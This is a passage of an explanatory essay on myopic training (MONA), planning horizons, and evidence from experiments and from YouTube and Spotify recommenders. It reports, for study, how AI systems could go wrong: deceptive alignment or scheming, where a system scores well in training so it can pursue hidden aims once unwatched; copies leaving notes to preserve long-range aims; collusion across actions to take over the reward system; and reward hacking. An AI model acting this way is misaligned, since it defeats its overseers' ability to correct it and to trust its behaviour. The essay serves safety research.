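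Short-sighted training could also produce a far-sighted system if the scores depend on predictions about the long term. Suppose a programmer scores each new software feature a model writes by how many users it is likely to attract. The model could learn to score well by forecasting user numbers itself, and end up aiming at user growth. Ngo similarly argues that training a model on an overseer's approval can give it the overseer's long-term goals, even if the training is myopic.

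Developers can also lengthen the horizon when they choose between systems. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the delivery assistant with a one-step horizon and releases the one that moves the most delivery dates. Every update was myopic, but the final choice depended on the results of whole jobs. This selection is weak, since choosing one version out of 20 supplies only about four bits of information. Nobody knows how much such selection would produce long-range aims.

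Finally, a system can change after its release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that a system's aims may drift as it reflects on them, and that the changes may spread between copies through stored memories, shared context or continued training. A copy with a long-range aim has a reason to leave notes that preserve that aim, which a copy concerned only with its current task lacks. Long-range aims could therefore gradually become the most common, even if they were rare at first.

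### An experiment with an outer training loop

The best experimental evidence on choosing between systems comes from a small study by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, so that short-sighted and far-sighted learners should behave differently. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

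| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, the next round doesn't count, so the agent should learn to defect.

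With a standard learning algorithm, it almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The learners still used γ = 0, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate. More frequent replacement also made cooperation more common.

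Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why the outer loop can lead to cooperation. It can select for results over a longer period than a single round. It can also favour cooperation because of a correlation: a learner that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, and so earns more in the round the outer loop checks. To separate the two, they tried a different outer loop that maximised total reward over the last few rounds. This produced cooperation only when it counted more than one round.

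They also found that the correlation could be enough to produce cooperation without any outer loop. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it an unusual start, including an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

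The learners were very simple. In the main version of the game, the whole policy was one number, the probability of defecting, which can't contain a plan or an aim. The experiment therefore shows that training can favour far-sighted behaviour even when γ is 0, but not that it produces far-sighted aims. For developers, this means the horizon depends on the whole training process, including how they choose between versions of a system.

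Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the game, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner takes its place. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and the shortest interval. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping led to mostly cooperative behaviour.

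Context swapping failed in a more realistic test, a simulated news service in which reading an article increases a user's interest in similar ones and users return more often if they like what they see. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce this effect. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the service developed different audiences, so the best recommendations in one might be wrong for another.

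Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a modern language model. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats a system's changes to its own data as one of two main challenges from shifting data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies when methods such as repeated retraining can keep up with a population that changes partly because of the model's predictions and partly for other reasons. It does not address whether a short-sighted learner starts to steer its users.

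*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that most recommender systems in use optimise engagement myopically. If a company then picks the version that keeps users longest, that choice could act as an outer loop that selects for long-term retention.

### Deceptive alignment

Long-range aims are most worrying in a system that understands its own training. Researchers call a system deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue its aims later. Carlsmith calls this "scheming" when the purpose is to gain power.

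Suppose an assistant has wrongly learned to get suppliers to agree by any means, and its overseer would score an honest email 0.6 and a misleading one 0.4. If the assistant wants only this supplier's agreement, it writes the misleading email, and the low score leads training to change it. If it wants suppliers to keep agreeing for years to come, and knows that low scores lead to changes, it has a reason to write the honest email, because the higher score lets it keep its aim and act on it once nobody is checking. An assistant whose aims end with the current email has no such reason, because it gains nothing from how later versions of it behave.

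A one-step horizon still rewards this kind of deception, because the honest email earns its 0.6 immediately. MONA would reinforce the deceptive assistant's good behaviour just as it would a sincere assistant's. A short horizon can make the long-range aim less likely to develop, but once a system has the aim and understands its training, the aim may no longer show in its immediate scores.

Carlsmith describes two ways this could begin. In the first, a model develops a long-range aim by chance and later realises that scoring well will protect that aim. In the second, training itself makes the model's aims longer-term, because a far-sighted deceiver scores better than a short-sighted system with the wrong aim.

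The second route is difficult because training changes a model in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. Making an aim reach slightly further into the future may not be enough to start the deception. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. He doubts that any tiny change to the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future. But he doesn't rule the route out, because models have so many adjustable parameters that gradual paths may exist where nobody expects them. People once found it similarly hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

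### Training for short-range aims directly

If this kind of deception needs long-range aims, a developer could try to build a system that has none. Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) proposes a way to do this. The agent could reason about the distant future, but its goal would concern only its next action. For example, its goal might be to give the same answer as a trusted but very slow process, such as a person who could consult a huge number of copies of themselves. The agent would work out how that process would plan for the future, without having any goals of its own for that future.

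Hubinger didn't expect ordinary training to produce such an agent. He wanted to inspect the model's inner workings before it was capable of deception and steer it towards short-range aims. Each later round of training would have to preserve those aims. He thought the inspection would probably be the hardest part.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the work itself requires thinking ahead. To design a machine that has particular effects over hours or days, an AI has to reason about those effects, however the AI itself is built. Hubinger agreed, but said that an AI could reason this way in pursuit of a goal about its own output.

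Other commenters doubted that an agent's reasoning and aims would stay so neatly separate. One of them, dxu, argued that an agent that copies a far-sighted process closely enough to be useful will also copy any deception, while one that copies too loosely to pick up the deception will probably lose the useful planning too. Hubinger's answer was to copy a process that isn't deceptive. Much of the safety then comes from that process, and someone still has to find one that is both trustworthy and capable enough.

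Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate a far-sighted process wouldn't adopt that process's long-term goals. Hubinger accepted that this kind of training would probably go wrong without his other steps. But Anthony DiGiovanni pointed out a gap in those steps. The inspection tools only need to work on a model that isn't yet deceptive, while each round of training produces a more capable model that might be deceptive.

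Researchers also disagreed about whether anyone could define such an agent. Hubinger cited a decision rule called LCDT, under which an agent assumes that its actions can't influence other agents and so has no incentive to deceive them. Joe Collman agreed that LCDT would remove this incentive, but expected the agent to be useless. To imitate a person, it would have to simulate one, and it would then assume that nothing it did could affect the person in the simulation.

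Yudkowsky's objection shows that a useful agent needs long-range reasoning, which Hubinger never denied. Whether agents that reason this way also tend to have long-range aims is an empirical question, and nobody in the discussion had data on it.

### Systems that seek reward over different spans

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what might happen if training produces systems that aim at reward or something close to it. It sorts these systems by how far ahead they aim and compares them with schemers.

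| What the system aims at | How far the aim reaches | What this means for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the action | The credit that training gives to one action | One action is rarely enough to take over, though actions might collude |
| Reward on the episode | All actions that share a reward | Developers would probably notice some misbehaviour early on |
| Influence in deployment | As long as developers keep selecting which systems to use | The system hides whatever might lead developers to replace it |
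| Long-term power (scheming) | Decades or more | The system behaves well in training as a means to power |

When the only reward comes at the end of a task and there is no discounting, a system that seeks return on each action behaves the same as one that seeks reward on the episode, so training can't favour either. MONA scores each action separately, which favours the system that seeks return on each action. Redwood adds that MONA may produce neither kind of system, but one with a mixture of other drives.

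Redwood also suggests that a developer could make such a system more useful by telling it, after training, that on real jobs the approval score is always zero and only the final result counts. Each action would then work towards the final result, as in ordinary RL, although the system would still aim only at each action's own credit. However, the system would again gain from the multi-step hacks that MONA was meant to prevent.

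The system might also cooperate across its separate actions to take over. If it gained control of the reward system in its last few actions, it could give full marks to every earlier action that had helped. It wouldn't have to, because by then it would already have what it needed, so at earlier actions it might not risk helping. But it would lose almost nothing by sharing the reward, so even a slight tendency to return favours could be enough to sustain the cooperation. Redwood describes the arguments against expecting such collusion as fragile.

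The span also depends on what the system treats as an episode. If it gets a reward after each small job, it has little time to do anything drastic. If it treats its whole deployment as one long episode, taking control could become a practical way to earn reward. Redwood's analysis is theoretical and describes idealised types, whereas real systems would probably have mixed aims. Even a weak long-range aim could matter, because it might lead a system to undermine its developers whenever it would lose little reward by doing so and is unlikely to be caught.

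### How much the missing incentive helps

Myopic training still has some value. In the earlier example, an assistant can change a setting so that its emails skip approval. Ordinary RL reinforces this change on long jobs, whereas one-step training counts only its immediate downside. If an assistant's long-range aims lead it to change the setting, it is more likely to keep those aims under ordinary RL than under MONA.

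This supports the defenders' claim that removing the incentive makes long-range aims less likely. Carlsmith similarly says that training tends to remove long-range aims that waste effort. But training pushes against these aims only when a far-sighted act lowers the immediate score, and a deceptive system's good behaviour does not lower it.

Training and aims could be even less closely linked in a model-based planner, which predicts the results of possible plans and picks the one whose results seem best. Such a system could carry out a plan much longer than any period over which training rewarded it. A ten-year-old can plan a career for the next 30 years without ever having been rewarded over such a period. The comparison shows that such a planner can have long-range aims, but it is weak evidence of how likely those aims are, especially in today's language models, which learn very differently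 from children.

### Measuring a system's horizon

A developer can look for long-range aims by offering the system a trade. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to collect gold coins. The developer lets it give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and trains it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model that also wants coins after the episode might turn the trade down to avoid being changed.

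Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. A system that seeks only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to use it. A system that seeks influence should leave its reward alone. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and a developer who trains against bad results may just teach the system to be suspicious.

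To test whether short-sighted training makes a model itself short-sighted, a developer could train two copies of the model on the same tasks, one with ordinary RL and one with MONA, and then offer both the same choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but researchers have used tests designed for people to measure how language models make these choices.

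*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to be future-oriented when making decisions as an AI.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the internals of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model, and also measures how steeply models discount future money. People in the comparison group had a discount rate of about 0.013, while the models' rates were below 0.005. Under the formula psychologists usually use, with delays in days, $100 due in 100 days is worth about $43 now at the human rate and at least $67 at the models' rates.

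This apparent patience was inconsistent. The researchers asked Qwen to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when the money had to arrive within one to five years. Only the $20,000 met the deadline, but Qwen chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, got at least 95% right. A model that can't match a plan to a deadline may not have a stable horizon to measure.

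The results from Qwen's internal activity were clearer. Using that activity, a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term preferences with up to 99.2% accuracy. The researchers also added a pattern to the activity in one layer, which made the relative odds of long-term answers about 3.4 times as high. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that they studied one model on one financial task, and a choice between sums of money may reflect the model's prediction of what a sensible investor would do rather than its own aims. The same layers also carried unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was. A similar signal in a model trained with MONA could mean that the model had long-range aims of its own, or only that it was predicting what its overseer would find useful later.

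## What does a short horizon cost in usefulness?

Short-sighted training limits what a system can learn to do and requires an overseer to score every step, whatever effect it has on the system's aims. The loss of usefulness varies a great deal between tasks, and in some kinds of learning a shorter horizon improves the results.

### Strategies nobody would approve in advance

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring the move at the time would probably also have marked it as a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans.

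Go has an exact definition of winning, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and Farquhar and colleagues don't think people can generally tell which. Using MONA means giving up the discoveries along with the hacks. In early 2025, the researchers considered this a poor trade for the systems of the time, which could do only limited harm, and advised developers not to use MONA on them yet.

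Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about experts shows that a MONA agent can still outperform people if its approval score is the result an expert would get by taking over. The invented numbers below give the chance of winning a game after each of three possible moves.

| Move | If the expert plays on | If a very strong agent plays on |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's usual move | 50% | 55% |
| An unusual move | 60% | 65% |
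| A baffling move | 30% | 90% |

An agent that imitates the expert plays the usual move, while a MONA agent plays the unusual one. The MONA agent can make a similar improvement at every later move, so it wins at least 60% of the time. Ordinary RL can learn the baffling move, which helps only if followed by moves the expert wouldn't find. An overseer who knew how strong the agent was might still approve the baffling move without understanding it.

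A short horizon can also seem to reduce usefulness more than it does. Ordinary RL will almost always earn more of the measured reward, because it maximises that reward directly. But in the coding experiment, the MONA model earned less reward and wrote better programs. A developer who compares only the rewards will count every successful hack as a benefit of the longer horizon.

### The labour of scoring every step

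If an assistant practises a 40-step delivery job 10,000 times, ordinary RL can train it with 10,000 scores, one at the end of each attempt. MONA needs a score for every step, which makes 400,000, most of which are forecasts.

For the best-known set of human step scores, used in a 2023 study of mathematical reasoning, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Each label recorded only whether a step was correct, which is easier to judge than whether a step will prove useful. A language model can do the scoring far more cheaply, as it did in the MONA coding experiment, but the developer then has to check that the model's forecasts of usefulness are good.

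### Actions that pay off later

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a report but doesn't say who will read it. A long draft looks helpful right away, while a question about the readers looks like a delay, even if it would save two rewrites. A model trained on ratings of that reply alone learns to guess who the readers are instead of asking.

In 2025, Wu, Galley and colleagues introduced CollabLLM, a training method that scores each reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. Another language model simulates the user for the next few turns, and the score depends on the quality of the work, the length of the conversation and how well the model engages the user. On average across document writing, coding and mathematics, CollabLLM improved task performance by 18.5% over the comparison models, and language models rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, it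 raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

The comparison models had not received the extra training, so these figures combine the benefit of looking ahead with the benefit of more training. They also don't show that a one-step horizon has to lose the benefit of looking ahead. Like MONA, CollabLLM trains one reply at a time and gets its foresight from the score. CollabLLM bases that score on a simulation of the rest of the conversation, and Farquhar and colleagues rank simulated outcomes of this kind among the least safe options on their list. A MONA overseer would have to forecast the conversation instead, and might approve of a clarifying question because they expect it to save time. Nobody seems to have tested how much of CollabLLM's improvement such forecasts would recover.

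Forecasts can't replace results when the overseer doesn't know which action works better. An overseer who hasn't noticed that suppliers reply faster to emails with short subject lines will score long and short ones equally, and a MONA assistant won't learn to prefer the short ones.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

Looking far ahead is useful only if the agent's predictions are reasonably accurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied agents that estimate from limited data how the world responds to each action, then plan using that estimate. They measured success with a discount factor of 0.99 but let the agents plan with a lower one. When data were scarce, the agents often did better when they planned with a lower discount factor.

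A short horizon can make an assistant more useful when it has little data, because it reduces overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Suppose the assistant has dealt with only two suppliers, and both happened to offer a discount a month after it asked for a brochure. If it plans a month ahead, it will waste time asking every supplier for brochures. If it plans only a week ahead, the expected discount is too far off to affect its decision.

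Jiang and colleagues make this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some rules for how the world responds. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and when γ is close enough to 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, as in their experiments, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies the agent has to choose from, the more likely a bad one is to look best by chance.

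They also prove an upper limit on how much the agent loses by planning with γ instead of planning perfectly. With high probability, the loss is at most

R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × E

where γ₀ is the discount factor that measures success, R is the largest possible reward, and E is an error term that shrinks with more data and grows with the number of candidate policies. The first part is the cost of being short-sighted, and the second is the cost of trusting an inaccurate model.

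With R = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, planning at γ = 0.9 makes the first part 90 and multiplies the error E by 200. Planning at γ = 0.99 reduces the first part to 0 but multiplies E by 20,000. Since the total reward can't exceed 100 in this case, the formula is more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than its size. More data reduces E and so lengthens the best planning horizon.

This advantage of a short horizon disappears when the model is accurate. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that the loss from planning fewer steps ahead then depends on features of the task, such as its rewards and how actions change the situation.

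Recent systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tests an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings on four control tasks. The best planning horizon for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual setting of 6. The agent replans after every real observation, so it has less need for long predictions. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every language model tested was less accurate at predicting its next three steps than at predicting only the next one.

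These findings give developers a reason besides safety to shorten horizons, but that reason gets weaker as models improve. Reward hacking doesn't go away in the same way because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, an agent can exploit a badly specified reward even if it generalises perfectly from its training. A developer who keeps the horizon short only to avoid overfitting will therefore want to lengthen it as the agent becomes more capable, which is when the safety argument against doing so gets stronger.

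### Learning a long task in shorter pieces

Robotics researchers have found another reason to shorten horizons. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recorded data for four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as moving eight cubes into position. Standard methods failed to solve all four even with a billion recorded steps, and making one of the models up to 35 times larger wasn't enough.

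Many of these methods estimate the value of each situation from the estimated value of the next, so errors accumulate as the estimates pass backwards from the goal. Park and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent must choose the right action at each of up to 4,096 positions and goes back to the start after a mistake. Passing value back 64 positions per update instead of one shortens the chain of estimates for the longest lock from about 4,096 to about 64. With this change, the errors were much smaller and the agent did better on long locks.

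Their own method, SHARSA, also splits the decision between one part of the agent that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, although neither mastered them all. This is strong evidence that long chains of estimates are hard to learn from. But the agent still learns to reach the final goal, however far away it is, so "horizon reduction" here doesn't remove the reward for an early step that helps much later.

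Language models that learn only from final results can go many runs without a reward on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task in about one run in 194 (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%) and a 100-step task in about one run in 38,000. If only completed tasks earn a reward, the other runs give no indication of which steps were good.

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with short tasks. They joined school-level mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next, and rewarded only the final answer. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table gives the model's accuracy on new chains.

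| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed together | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 8.6% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

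If mistakes were independent, a model with 82.8% accuracy on single problems would solve about 69% of two-problem chains. The untrained model solved half as many, so longer tasks seem to need other skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The curriculum taught some of these skills and also helped with harder problems, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, from 5.1% to 10.5%.

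Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of this kind of learning, that lengthening tasks gradually reduces the number of runs needed for a useful update. That number grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to task length if the AI masters each length before moving to the next. The proof assumes that each additional step needs a separate skill and that the AI doesn't forget earlier skills. Scoring every step gives the same reduction, so the step scores that make MONA expensive could also make long tasks easier to learn.

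A curriculum that ends at full length gives no protection against multi-step reward hacking. In its last stage, an early action gets credit for any improvement to the final result, just as it would if all training were at full length. The table compares how the methods treat a distant result.

| Method | What gets shorter | Does a distant result still train early steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a lower γ | How much later rewards count in the plan | Yes, but less |
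| Horizon reduction in robotics | The chain of estimates or decisions | Yes |
| Curriculum | The tasks used early in training | Yes, by the last stage |
| MONA | How far back a reward counts | No, if approval ignores outcomes |

A developer could stop the curriculum early. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 8.6%, about four-fifths of the gain from training on chains of up to five. This suggests skills learned on short tasks can carry over to longer ones the developer never trains on. But the result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, and its accuracy on the long chains was still very low.

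### Step scores and final results

Training language models on step scores has had mixed results. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that scoring steps and scoring final answers led to similar error rates on school mathematics problems, and that scoring final answers needed less labelling. However, models trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues reported a clearer advantage for step scores on harder problems. They generated many solutions to each problem and used a scoring model to pick one. A scorer trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers. But they did not use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions, and a scorer that is good at choosing between finished solutions can still be easy to exploit once a model trains against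 it.

DeepSeek ran into this problem while developing its reasoning model R1, released in 2025. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge automatically whether one was correct, and they reported that using a model trained to score steps inevitably led to reward hacking. They succeeded with simpler rewards, mainly for correct final answers. The accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

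This is mostly evidence about how finely to score, and it is weaker evidence against short horizons than it looks. R1-Zero wrote its reasoning and answer in a single reply, with no outside response in between. The whole reply is one step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, so a developer could reward the final answer in the same way under MONA. The same is true of the chains in the *H1* experiments. A one-step horizon becomes restrictive when the model uses tools, reads the results and continues.

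Agents have the most trouble with long tasks of that kind. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, covering websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks needed more steps, success fell sharply and mistakes in planning and memory made up a larger share of the failures.

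In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-task agents. They found that in both training and evaluation, a single final mark becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by adding more detailed signals about the steps. They warn that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may share the same mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent could learn to look productive without making progress, and its evaluators wouldn't notice. The survey is broad, but one person classified all the papers, largely with automatic rules.

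Much of this work still relies on rewarding final results. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent mainly on whether its final answer was correct. They added a bonus for using tools, which was worth up to 15% of the answer's score and reached its maximum after 30 calls. Wrong answers earned no bonus, because otherwise the agent might have learned to make pointless searches. Every search in a run received credit from the same overall reward. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks.

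The growing use of step scores may reduce the work of adopting MONA, because developers are already building some of the tools it needs. But a developer using MONA would also have to stop rewarding early steps for the final result, which is often the easiest part of the reward to check on long tasks.

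## Have companies been lengthening the horizon, and why?

The best-documented commercial use of longer horizons is in recommender systems, which choose the videos, podcasts or posts an app shows each user. YouTube and Spotify have published live tests in which they replaced a short-term reward with a longer-term one, and in both cases people watched or listened more. Developers of language-model agents are also building systems for longer tasks, but they publish much less about the rewards they use.

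### From clicks to habits

A typical recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, or how much of it they will watch, and shows the items that score highest. The scores don't account for what the user does later, so the horizon is one step. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes most practical recommenders as myopic in this way and reports a test of a replacement, SlateQ, on YouTube's home page.

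SlateQ estimates each video's long-term value, which is how much engagement to expect from the user from now on if they click on it. It learns this from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. When a user clicks on a video, the training target is

engagement with that video + expected long-term value of the next visit

The second term averages the long-term values of the videos on offer at the next visit, weighted by how likely the user is to click on each. Because every visit's value includes the next one's, earlier recommendations get credit for later visits, as in ordinary RL. The system then ranks videos by their chance of a click multiplied by their long-term value.

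People may come back to YouTube after ten minutes or ten days, so Ie and colleagues discounted rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of steps. If the discount factor were 0.9 per day, a visit one hour later would keep 99.6% of its weight, and a visit ten days later 35%. They also ignored all rewards after a fixed number of days.

The live test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users and compared SlateQ with YouTube's production model, which optimised immediate engagement. Both used the same network design and inputs, so the test isolates the effect of the horizon fairly well. Ie and colleagues found that SlateQ's users had more engagement time per session, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant.

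Their simulations suggest one reason. A myopic recommender raised total engagement 4.5% above the level that random recommendations achieved, while the best long-horizon version raised it by 9.7% and recommended better documents. The longer horizon served the simulated users well only because the designers had made them stay longer when the recommended documents were of higher quality.

The switch also took fairly little new work. SlateQ reuses the short-horizon system's logs, inputs, click predictions and servers, so a company with a good short-horizon recommender already has most of what it needs to build a long-horizon one.

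Spotify had a more specific problem, which was that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how the company stopped ranking podcasts by the chance of a first listen and used this score instead:

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of days the user returns to the show in the next 60)

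Suppose 10% of users would try a celebrity interview show and return on one later day, while 5% would try a history show and return on nine later days. The old system ranks the interview show higher. The new one, counting the first day as well, scores the interview show 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 and the history show 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

Rewards within the 60 days count equally, and later ones don't count at all. Maystre and colleagues could have used a discount factor of 59/60, which also has an effective horizon of 60 days, but they chose a fixed window because it was long enough to capture a listening habit and short enough to measure in an experiment. Two earlier recommenders they cite used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, giving effective horizons of about two and ten recommendations.

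The table summarises the live tests, including a later one from Spotify.

| Test | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube home page, three weeks | Immediate engagement | More engagement time per session |
| Spotify banner, one recommendation followed for 60 days | Chance of a first listen | 81% more minutes on the recommended show |
| Spotify podcast shelf, nine weeks | Chance of a first listen | 1.7% more podcast listening across the app in week 8 |
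| Spotify podcast shelf, two months | Spotify's earlier 60-day method | Over 10% more 60-day minutes per recommendation seen |

The 81% figure covers only the 63% of users for whom the choice of method could change the recommendation, and it counts only their listening to the one recommended show. The median user's listening rose by a similar amount, so the increase doesn't come from a few enthusiasts. The old system had been maximising the number of people who tried the recommended show, and that number fell.

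The 1.7% gain is commercially more impressive because it covers all podcast listening in the app, while Spotify changed only the order of shows on one shelf. The gain also took weeks to appear, so a company that stopped the experiment early would have seen much less benefit from the longer horizon.

Many recommenders may have stayed myopic because the long-term effect of a single recommendation is hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring its effect on months of listening to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. They avoided this problem by predicting only future listening to the recommended show, which in their illustrative tests needed up to 120,000 times less data than more general methods. They give no indication that companies had kept horizons short for safety.

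A 60-day horizon also made the system slow to learn about new podcasts, because it had to wait 60 days to measure whether listeners kept coming back. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Spotify's solution, which updates an estimate of this every day as listeners return or drop away. In a simulation using real listening records for 200 shows, this method did almost as well as a hypothetical system given all 60 days of data at once. A system that used only next-day returns did much worse.

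Spotify then tested the method on hundreds of millions of users. For newly released shows, listening over 60 days for each recommendation seen rose by more than 50%. The company later rolled out a version to all users. The comparison system already had a 60-day horizon, so *Impatient Bandits* measures the value of faster feedback rather than a longer horizon. But faster feedback removes one of the main practical reasons for keeping a horizon short.

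### Users who are easier to satisfy

These tests measured how much users watched and listened, which can rise without users being better off. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a recommender with a long horizon has an incentive to change what people like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. An app with thousands of true-crime podcasts and only a few about jazz may get more listening in the long run by turning a jazz fan into a true-crime fan.

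In their simulation, a recommender trained with RL pushed users' preferences towards the same spot. A myopic recommender did this too, but to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences would have drifted the other way. Engagement scores can't be used to detect these shifts, since a user whose tastes have completely changed may be just as engaged as before.

Carroll and colleagues therefore measure how much the user would have valued the same choices if their preferences had developed without the recommender's influence. Suppose a user ends up choosing a true-crime podcast that they value at 0.9, but would have valued at 0.3 without that influence. The 0.6 difference counts against the recommender. By this kind of measure, the RL recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one.

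The objection is sound in theory, but these numbers are weak evidence about real apps. The simulated users followed an existing model of how preferences change, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also only approximate users' "natural" preferences, using random recommendations to stand in for having no recommender.

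Shortening the horizon removed the myopic recommender's incentive to shift users' preferences, but the recommender still shifted them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest predicting these shifts from past data before a system goes live, and penalising a recommender that causes too many. By their measure, the myopic recommender did 40% worse than one they had trained with such a penalty. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the penalty trained the recommender to do well on that measure, but the result shows that a developer might address the problem without shortening the horizon.

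Spotify's method falls somewhere in between. It credits a recommendation with later listening to the same show, and assumes for simplicity that the recommendation doesn't affect listening to anything else. The score therefore doesn't reward changing someone's tastes so that other podcasts appeal to them. But it favours shows that people find hard to give up, and counting minutes doesn't distinguish those from shows that people value.

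### Agents for tasks that last hours or days

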